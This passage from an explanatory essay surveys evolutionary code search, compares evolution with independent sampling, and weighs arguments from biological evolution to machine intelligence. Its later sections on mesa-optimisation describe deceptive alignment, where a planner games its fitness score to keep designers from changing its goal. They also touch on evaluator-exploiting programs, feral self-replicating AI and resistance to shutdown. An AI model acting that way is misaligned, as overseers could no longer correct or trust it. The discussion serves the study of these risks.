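| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

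Two of the "matched or beat" results for each simple method are ties, on the uncertainty inequality and on a problem about distances between points. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. AlphaEvolve did far better than all three methods on the sphere problem, though it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. The study is good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra components add little at this budget. It is weaker evidence against building on earlier programs, because the sequential method, the better of the two simple methods, also does that.

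Changing the problem helped more than changing the search. In the uncertainty inequality, a candidate is a sum of standard curves, and the program sets how much of each to include. With the usual limit of four curves, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the earlier bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Restricting the circle-packing problem to radii of at most 0.1 held all three methods to the same score of 2.514.

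The effect of the prompt can also be mistaken for the effect of the search method. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice on packing circles, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. If only one system in a comparison gets such advice, the results therefore reflect the advice as well as the search method.

Some comparisons favour evolution over simpler methods. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolves programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. With 64 candidates per run, evolution kept improving while independent sampling gained little after the first few draws. Both methods had the same number of candidates, but their budgets may have differed.

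### Counting the cost in tokens

An evolution prompt contains the program being repaired and several others, while a prompt for a fresh program contains only the task. Oved and colleagues measured the difference in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that users pay for. They analysed 600 runs across five tasks and three systems: EvoX, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. One evolved candidate took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and one independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. Independent sampling could make nearly six attempts with the tokens used for one evolved candidate.

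At equal token cost, evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and in one of these it was slightly behind. In the other three it was ahead by 23 to 28%, and all three were on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle such that even the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. These figures exclude programs that scored high through errors in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues tested the tasks on other models too:

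| Task | Evolution's lead with GPT-5 mini | With another model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Packing circles | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Sending data between cloud regions | −1 to 5% | 53 to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Ordering database transactions | 2 to 4% | 15 to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Placing language models on servers | 0% | 6 to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

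On the last three tasks, the average lead is about 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The value of evolution therefore depends as much on the model as on the task, and the 12-out-of-15 result is not a general rule.

Evolution's leads over independent sampling are also lower bounds, because the comparison had to stop when the 8,000 independent samples for each task ran out. By then it had used only about a fifth of the evolved candidates. Evolution's scores were still rising, while independent sampling had nearly stopped improving. On circle packing, the last doubling of the number of independent samples did not improve the score.

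Oved and colleagues say that evolution's apparent advantage is often "an accounting artifact", but their figures support this only partly. With GPT-5 mini, the average lead was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal tokens, and most tasks showed little advantage by either count. A small percentage lead can also matter more than it appears to. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record beat the previous one by less than 0.1%, so a 4% lead is enormous for a mathematician who wants a record, though it may not be worth the extra effort for an engineer who wants a good schedule by the afternoon.

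Results also depend on how the budget is divided between the number of runs and their length. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, varied both. On the task of sending data between cloud regions, EvoX came last of the three systems when each had one run and first when each had 40. On the server task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. Rankings in this field are often based on one run per system, so they can put the wrong system first.

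### Keeping only the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reduced the loop to a single program. Hill Sampling uses a model to generate 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, runs every edited version, and replaces the program if one of them scores at least as well. It has no archive, islands or other means of preserving diversity.

One system, using a small open model and 512 edits per round, found the best published packing of 26 circles in 14 rounds and less than five hours. It beat the previous published record only in the eighth decimal place, but it clearly did not need a complicated search to match that record. It also beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, scoring 0.380898 against 0.380923 (lower is better), though another system had already done slightly better. On sums and differences of sets, it reached 96% of AlphaEvolve's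 score.

Beck and colleagues tried adding standard evolutionary techniques on the overlap problem, including using several parents, choosing parents that differed from each other, keeping separate subpopulations, and reusing the output of earlier runs. None of these helped significantly, and most made the results worse. Every method received the same number of model responses, so longer prompts were not penalized.

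This seems to contradict the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the archive helped, and the earlier finding that following the best score gets a search stuck on deceptive problems. This is possibly because a model can rewrite half a program in one edit, so with 512 attempts it can often escape a local optimum, which small random mutations can't do. The three problems may also not be very deceptive. Beck and colleagues' results suggest starting with the simple method, but they cover too few tasks to rule out that archives help on others.

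In the sets problem, the starting program limited the search in a way that more diversity would not have fixed. It looked for sets of whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. When Beck and colleagues removed the starting program, mentioned in the prompt that good sets are sparse, and used a different model, the score rose to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

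### When step-by-step improvement pays

A simplified calculation shows why tasks differ so much. Suppose that a good program needs s separate improvements, and that the model gets any one of them right in one attempt out of ten. A fresh program has to contain all of them at once, which takes about 10ˢ attempts. Evolution can keep each improvement and look for the next, which takes about 10 × s attempts. If an evolved candidate costs six times as much as a fresh one, the costs, measured in fresh programs, are:

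| Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 900 |

Independent sampling works better than evolution if the model can write a good program almost in one go, but evolution works better once the program needs three or more steps that the model is unlikely to combine by itself. The clearest example of such a program is the one for matrix multiplication, which took 15 successive changes. A stronger model may get several steps right at once, which reduces the number of separate steps, s, and with it the advantage of evolution. It may also make progress on problems where a weaker model could not find even the first step.

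The Heilbronn problem seems to need many steps, since editing a good program keeps improving it. On most of the other tasks, programs that GPT-5 mini wrote from scratch were almost as good as evolved ones. Repeated work also helps in machine learning competitions, but for a different reason. Gideoni and colleagues found that programs written from scratch for these competitions almost never ran, because of unexpected details in the data, so they had to let both simple methods, the sequential method and independent sampling, debug their programs. With debugging, the sequential method beat AIDE, a purpose-built system, in six of ten competitions, while independent sampling beat it in only two.

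The calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score. If the first nine steps of a solution leave the score unchanged, as in the Checksum exercise, selection cannot favour programs that have completed some of them. Evolution then has no advantage unless the evaluator gives credit for partial progress or the model detects that progress in the code.

Oved and colleagues recommend checking whether a task benefits from search before choosing a search method. One test that needs little compute is to draw independent samples until more of them no longer raise the best score, then ask the model to edit the best program. If the edits keep improving it, a longer evolutionary run is probably worthwhile.

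## The argument from biological evolution to machine intelligence

Code evolution starts with a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. Biological evolution produced the human brain without any such starting point. It is the only known process that has produced general intelligence without a designer, so people often cite it when discussing whether machine intelligence could emerge without anyone first working out how to build it.

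### Two arguments from one fact

Chalmers (2010) gives a short version of the argument in *The Singularity*. Evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution could do this, people can produce human-level AI before long (within centuries). Human-level AI will therefore come, unless something like a disaster or a decision not to build it prevents it. Chalmers supports the second step by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should produce it much faster.

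A critic could reply that evolution needed supernatural help or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers therefore suggests saying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second step more plausible, but the first is no longer a plain fact of biology. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that human intelligence evolved, but it is much harder to establish that it evolved without extraordinary luck.

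Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people tend to run together. Both start with the same premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolutionary processes.

The argument from problem difficulty adds the premises that if producing human-level intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers either, and that if it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. This argument leaves open how they will do it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds the premise that computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as took place in our evolutionary past. Running an evolutionary search on such computers should then produce human-level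 intelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the premise that engineers can match evolution depends on optimism about human problem-solving, which the history of life does not justify. But if someone is so optimistic that they expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, they don't need the argument from evolution.

### What our own existence can show

Shulman and Bostrom argue that intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve even though it evolved on Earth. They compare two scenarios. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the second, there is no such path, and only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ develops it. In both scenarios, every species able to ask how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve.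 This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the observers' existence determines part of what they can observe.

Philosophers disagree about whether one's existence is evidence in such a case, and two principles give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, their existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

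Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, you consider heads and tails equally likely before you learn this. Everyone is in the first ten rooms under heads, but only 1% of people are under tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. With self-indication added, you start out considering tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, and you end up with even odds.

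Under self-sampling, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth favours neither scenario, because all evolved intelligent beings find that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether success is common or rare. Self-indication overwhelmingly favours the easy scenario. If the two scenarios seemed equally likely at first, the easy one becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, because it contains that many times more observers like us. Even biological evidence that favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

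Self-indication is an uncomfortable principle because it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided that idea starts with any positive probability. Defenders of self-indication accept this. Even on their view, the best hypothesis is not that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because it took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth. If it usually appeared quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet that old with no intelligent species before them.

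### Octopuses, crows and locks

People who reject self-indication need evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect. The effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among the observers' own ancestors, so similar abilities in other lineages are evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. The lineages of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Evolving abilities like these from a primitive nervous system therefore probably doesn't require extraordinary luck.

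The evidence has two gaps. Nervous systems evolved only once, so all these animals may owe their abilities to the same lucky event. And no other living species has reached the human level, though humans may have prevented that by taking over the tool-user niche. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that octopus or crow brains may work in ways that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence, just as a program that excels at chess is hard to adapt to anything else.

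The timing of evolution is also evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence took roughly 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which can support life for about 5.5 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter found it suspicious that these two times are so close. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and the typical time could be far shorter or far longer than a planet's habitable period. If it were far shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. If it were far longer, intelligence would evolve on only a few planets, but observers on those planets would still find that it had evolved before their time ran out. Carter concluded that intelligence is probably very rare. His conclusion depends on giving little initial probability to a typical time of a few billion years, and it doesn't show which part of the process was hard.

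Robin Hanson, an economist, used the same facts to estimate how many hard steps there were. A hard step is one that would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. If evolution has to complete n such steps in order, the chance of finishing by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that finish within the habitable period, the share that finish in the first 80% of it is therefore 0.8ⁿ. If Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, we are roughly 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, 21% of successful planets would finish this early. With 20 steps the share would be about 1%, and with 100 it would be one in five billion, so there were probably only a few hard steps.

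But the calculation doesn't limit how hard each step was. Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that would take 100 hours on average looks the same as one that would take a million years, because each took some fraction of the hour. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would also fit the timing.

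The implications for AI depend on where the hard steps were. If they were the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can skip them, since computers run on electricity and need no metabolism. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Together with the evidence from octopuses and crows, this makes it less likely that the great difficulty lay in improving existing brains. The first nervous systems are then the most worrying candidate for a hard step. The premise that evolving intelligence is not extremely hard has strong support under self-indication and perhaps moderate support without it.

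### How much computing evolution did

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also requires enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom make a three-part estimate of how much it would take to simulate, within one year, every nervous system in evolutionary history.

1. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Another factor of ten allows for all other animals, giving 10²⁵.
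2. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second. More abstract models need 100 to 1,000 times fewer, so the minimum is about one operation per second. A realistic model of a neuron's electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models up to 10,000 times more than that, or about 10¹⁰.
3. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than real time.

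Multiplying these gives the required speed:

low end: 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ operations per second

high end: 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a thousand times too low, because it would allow each neuron only one operation every 1,000 seconds. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and their comparison with Moore's law assumed that computers take 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that pace, reaching 10³¹ would take about a century, and 10³⁴ about 120 years.

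Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, arrived at a similar figure by a different method. The forecast estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its six reference points, the "evolution anchor", is the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 operations per second, and assumes that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they perform 10²⁵ operations per second. Over the 600 million years since neurons appeared, rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

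That number is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates. A computer that performed 10³⁴ operations per second for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ in total, so the low end of their range is close to Cotra's estimate.

Today's computing is far below either figure. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training.

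| | Operations per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end, recalculated | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ in one year |
| Shulman and Bostrom, high end | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ in one year |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10²⁵ | 10⁴¹ in 10¹⁶ seconds |
| All AI chips, January 2026 | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁹ in one year |
| Training of Grok 4 | – | 5 × 10²⁶ |

All the AI chips that existed in January 2026, running continuously, would need about 200 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations. Growth in computing would greatly shorten this time. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations a little over 20 years after Grok 4. That run would be 200 trillion times as large as Grok 4's, and the trend so far does not show that such growth is possible.

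### Why the estimate could be far off

A deliberate search could skip much of what evolution did. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, not intelligence, and the minds it produces may not share that aim. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Cotra adds that animal populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they know of no good way to narrow this down.

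Existing systems suggest that training an AI can take far less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ operations to train. By Cotra's estimate, the animal world performs that many in less than a second. By the same estimate, training Grok 4 took as many operations as 50 seconds of evolution, though neither system learned by anything like natural selection.

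Other considerations push the estimate up. One is that a computer has to simulate an environment, while animals evolved in one that already existed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of how much computation this would take. The lowest adds at most about 10³⁰ operations, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would take 10⁶⁰. Intelligence seems unlikely to require this much realism, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

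The selection effect can also increase the computation needed. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, simulating a single planet will probably fail, and the search may need to simulate a million. One of the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected raises the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude for this reason. In the scenario where intelligence evolves on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no computer could ever be fast enough.

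Ahuja and Schmidt also estimated evolution's computation without counting neurons. They took the energy that Earth has received from the sun and assumed that life turned it into computation as efficiently as the human body does. This gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, a fifth of Cotra's figure. The agreement supports the estimates of how much computation evolution did, but it doesn't show how much of that work a search would have to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the required computation can be reduced enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that training such an AI would need roughly as much computation as evolution did.

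### Designing the learning algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more basic objection, which doesn't depend on computing power. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues that people will design the central learning algorithm of a general AI themselves, so no automated search will have to find it. Evolution designed the human brain's learning algorithm from scratch, but in AI, engineers write the learning algorithm, and training then fills in what the system knows. Byrnes therefore prefers a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution, the genome corresponds to their code, a lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking corresponds to the trained model.

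Technology has usually developed this way. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds and designed their aircraft themselves, rather than generating thousands of random ones and keeping those that flew best. Byrnes also argues that learning algorithms in particular suit human design. Automated search works best for programs that run quickly, because it has to run them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs meets both conditions, since it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture many details about how trucks look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles.

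AutoML-Zero partly supports Byrnes, since it searched trillions of programs and found techniques that people had already invented. AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, but engineers had already designed the training method.

One reply is that the objection counts only against the argument that people will repeat evolution on a computer. The argument from problem difficulty does not involve that prediction, and engineers who design a learning algorithm by hand would confirm its conclusion.

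Byrnes's own discussion of GPT-3, an early large language model, suggests another reply. People wrote the algorithm that trained GPT-3, but Byrnes concedes that the trained model is itself a learning algorithm of a sort, because its later layers apply what its earlier layers have worked out from the text it is given. Nobody programmed this ability; gradient training found it. Byrnes doubted that this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence. It has become much more capable in later language models, which by February 2026 could do many tasks that take a person hours, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Engineers still design how the model trains, as Byrnes predicted, but an automated search has produced more of how the trained model works than the comparison with the Wright brothers suggests.

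### What gradient training changes

Today's most capable AI came from gradient training on human data, not from simulating evolution or writing out intelligence by hand. Chalmers had listed machine learning as a possibility separate from artificial evolution. Gradient training needs far less trial and error than random mutation because it computes which way to adjust a model.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms has therefore lost most of its practical importance, as Astral Codex Ten's review of Cotra's forecast shows. Dropping the evolution anchor, along with every other reference point except a brain-sized network that plans over hours to days, would hardly have changed the forecast. The forecast was right that more computing power would drive progress, but it put the arrival of human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. The main error was assuming that better algorithms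 would improve computational efficiency by about 30% a year, when the improvement turned out to be about 200%.

The success of gradient training supports the argument from problem difficulty. If fairly simple learning rules can produce so many abilities, workable algorithms for intelligence are probably not as rare as in the scenario with one success in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. This evidence also avoids the selection effect, because people would exist to observe the outcome whether or not their machines could learn.

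Its weakness is the data that language models learn from. People wrote most of that text, and human intelligence was already the product of evolution. A model trained on it can pick up concepts, arguments and problem-solving methods that people took thousands of years to work out. The model's success shows that a machine can acquire a great deal of intelligence from existing minds with a modest amount of computation. It is much weaker evidence of how much computation it would take to find intelligence starting from nothing, as evolution did.

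These models are also undesigned in a narrower sense than brains, which evolved without anyone making design choices. Engineers choose a model's network structure, data and training objective, but nobody writes down the abilities that result.

### Evolution without a written score

A few computer experiments come closer to evolution in this respect, because nobody writes a fitness function for them. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory. Copying sometimes introduces errors, and the programs compete for memory and processor time. Programs that make more copies become more common, so selection happens without anyone scoring them. Ray started with a program that could copy itself, and shorter, parasitic programs soon appeared that used their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray insisted that Tierra was another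 instance of evolution, not a model of it.

The physicist Chris Adami built Avida as a more controllable successor. According to *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Avida also starts with a program that can only copy itself, but it gives extra processor time to programs that evolve certain logic functions. The experimenters choose which functions earn this reward, so Avida does have a written goal, though a program must still copy itself to benefit. Adami and the biologist Richard Lenski used Avida to trace every step from a simple self-copying program to one that performed many logic functions. Some mutations that were harmful when they occurred turned out to be essential steps toward later functions.

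Lenski said the result depends on the environment also favouring some of the intermediate forms. Avida's programs could reach complicated functions because they had already received processor time for simpler ones, a form of partial credit that the Checksum exercise lacks.

Both systems began with a self-copying program that a person had written. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, removed that starting point as well. They filled a simulated "soup" with short strings of random code, none of which could copy itself. The system repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite its own code, and separated the two halves. In several programming languages, self-copying programs eventually appeared and took over the soup. This happened even without random mutations, because the programs' changes to each other supplied enough variety. In one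 very minimal language, self-copying programs were possible but did not appear in the experiments.

This is the clearest evidence in computing that selection can begin without anyone setting a goal or supplying a first replicator. The experimenters still chose the language and the rules for joining programs, and these choices affected whether replication emerged.

None of these systems has come close to general intelligence. Avida's best-known results are logic functions, and its programs had short genomes, comparable to those of viruses. For most of Avida's first decade, every program in a population lived in the same uniform environment. The ecologist Paul Rainey objected that Avida captured almost none of the shifting interactions between organisms that drive selection in nature. In Tierra and in the soup, selection favors only making more copies, and a short program that copies itself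 quickly can succeed without learning anything. Intelligence would be an advantage only in a world where it helped programs copy themselves, and nobody yet knows how rich that world would have to be.

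## Whether a program selected for a goal pursues that goal

If an evolutionary search produced an intelligent program, it would have selected that program for its test scores, which don't show what the program would do with its intelligence outside the tests. What the designer wants, what the fitness function rewards, and what the program aims at, if anything, can all differ.

A designer might want a robot that can find its way out of buildings. The fitness function gives a program one point if the robot reaches the door of a test maze, and the door happens to be red. At least four quite different programs can earn the point. The table shows where each one takes the robot in the test maze and in two mazes outside the test.

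| Program | Test maze | New layout, red door | New layout, blue door and a red box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of moves | Door | Into a wall | Into a wall |
| A rule: head for anything red in view, otherwise follow the left-hand wall | Door | Door | Red box |
| A planner that compares routes on a map and takes the shortest one to a door | Door | Door | Door |
| The same planner, looking for something red | Door | Door | Red box |

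(The results for the rule assume that the wall leads the robot past the red object.)

All four programs get the same score on the test maze, so selection on that maze alone can't distinguish them. Adding mazes with other layouts would eliminate the list of moves, and adding blue doors would eliminate the two programs that head for red, but only if the designer thinks of blue doors. Those two programs are harder to tell apart, because they end up in the same place in all three mazes. If the red box were behind a pane of glass, the rule would drive the robot into the glass, while the planner would find a way round.

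### Search that produces searchers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition the two planners are optimisers, but the list and the rule are not. The definition depends on how a system works inside, so useful behaviour alone does not make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because only its designer searched for a way to do that.

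Evolutionary search is itself an optimiser, so a run that returns a planner involves two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the search the base optimiser and the planner a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" (the term is unrelated to Minsky's flat-topped hills). They use "outer alignment" to mean that the fitness function matches what the designer wants, which fails if the robot gets a point for reaching the door of a cupboard. "Inner alignment" means that the planner's own target matches the fitness function, which fails if the planner is looking for red things.

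The programs from AlphaEvolve's search mode differ from mesa-optimisers because the user asked for a program that searches. A mesa-optimiser arises without such a request, because searching helps with the task.

Hubinger and colleagues expect this mainly in varied environments, and give a small model to show why. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Let P be the number of bits that the outer search can supply, and N the number of kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. The selected program can add x bits in each situation by searching for itself, but finding a program able to do this costs the outer search f(x) bits. It has to divide the rest among the N situations, so each one receives

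(P − f(x)) / N + x

The outer search does best with the x that makes this largest. The paper leaves f open. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², for example, the results are:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

A planner is hardly worth searching for when there are only two kinds of maze, but with 60 it nearly doubles the optimisation that each maze receives. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that the kinds of maze have nothing in common, but in practice a rule tuned on one maze often helps in the next.

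Parsimony pressure, a preference for short programs, can have the same effect even with a single maze. If a planner takes 200 instructions and a list of moves takes one instruction per move, the planner is shorter for any route of more than 200 moves, so parsimony pressure would favour it on those routes.

Three other conditions make planners less likely, and ordinary genetic programming often has all three. First, a search that proceeds by small changes has to reach the planner through programs that mostly improve along the way, but half a planner may find no routes at all, and the scores may give it no credit. Second, a planner needs some way to store and reuse intermediate results, and the primitive set may have no loops or memory. Third, the evaluator cuts off slow candidates, and any penalty on running time favours rules worked out in advance over searching during the run.

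Hubinger and colleagues offered no experiments to support this theory, and expected mesa-optimisers mostly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They conceded that "optimiser" has no precise general definition, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one. They also assumed that a program that searches will have a coherent objective, and said that this assumption needs more work.

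### The human case

The standard example of a mesa-optimiser is the human brain. Spelled out, the argument goes as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants.
2. It produced brains that can plan, and so can do things that no ancestor did.
3. People mostly plan for things other than spreading their genes, such as food, sex and company.
4. For most of human history, getting these things also tended to produce descendants.
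5. Contraception breaks that connection, and people use it deliberately, including people who understand perfectly well what selection favoured.
6. Selection for one result can therefore produce a planner that pursues another, and the difference may show only when circumstances change.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) also starts from evolution to explain the idea to newcomers. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy that would not hold up under intense scrutiny, though to some extent an existence proof. That seems about right, since one species is enough to show that a mismatch between the goal selected for and the goal pursued is possible, but is poor evidence of how often it happens.

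Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, warned against evolving it. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that evolved code does what the user asked most of the time, under the tested circumstances, but may also do something else. He therefore considered evolution unsuited to building an AI that has to keep a fixed goal while repeatedly improving itself. His warning rests on the fact that evolution selects programs by their results. Gradient training also judges a network by its results.

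One reply is that evolution had much less control over people than training has over a network. Natural selection could only change genes, and genes build a brain that then learns for decades. When a person first heard of contraception, selection could not correct what that person's brain had come to value. Training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts the network that acts. Quintin Pope made a similar argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), and Byrnes's comparison of engineers with evolution suggests a similar conclusion. On this view, training is more like a person's learning over a lifetime than like the evolution of the species.

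How far this reply helps with evolutionary search depends on the candidate programs. An ordinary program tree doesn't learn while it runs, so selection acts directly on the program that produces the behavior. AutoML-Zero was closer to the human case because selection chose a learning algorithm, and the data then determined what that algorithm learned.

Another reply is that designers can look ahead. Natural selection could not try out contraceptives on early humans, but a designer can add blue doors to the test, read the code of a program that goes wrong, correct the fitness function and run the search again. This helps, but only with mismatches that show up in the tests or the code. Hubinger and colleagues describe a planner that would pass these checks while pursuing a different target. It models the fitness function and scores well because a high score serves its own target, for instance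 by keeping the designer from changing that target. They call this deceptive alignment.

### Natural selection and breeding

A related worry is that evolved programs will be selfish. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among AI systems amounts to natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that look after themselves at the expense of others. Genetic programming meets the minimal conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents.

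Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that the minimal conditions are a poor guide to what will evolve. Processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian, and the most important difference for AI is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Breeders select animals for traits that suit the breeder, such as docility, so the animals become docile however fierce the competition to become a parent. A farm animal's genes are still "selfish" in the technical sense that they spread when they cause more copies of themselves, but this doesn't make the animal aggressive.

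Genetic programming resembles selective breeding, since mutations are random but a person writes the rule for choosing parents. Code evolution is further from natural evolution, because the language model's changes are not random either. Tierra, where parasites evolved, is much closer to natural evolution.

The comparison with breeding gives a reason to doubt that evolved programs will fight for survival, but less reason to think that they will share the breeder's aims. Someone who breeds dogs for staying calm during inspections will get dogs that do so, but those dogs may or may not be calm with children. Boudry and Friederich also accept part of Hendrycks's warning. They agree that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, because they would then be under something much more like natural selection. They leave aside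 the separate argument that a capable planner might resist being switched off, whatever process had produced it, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

### Agents that learned the wrong target

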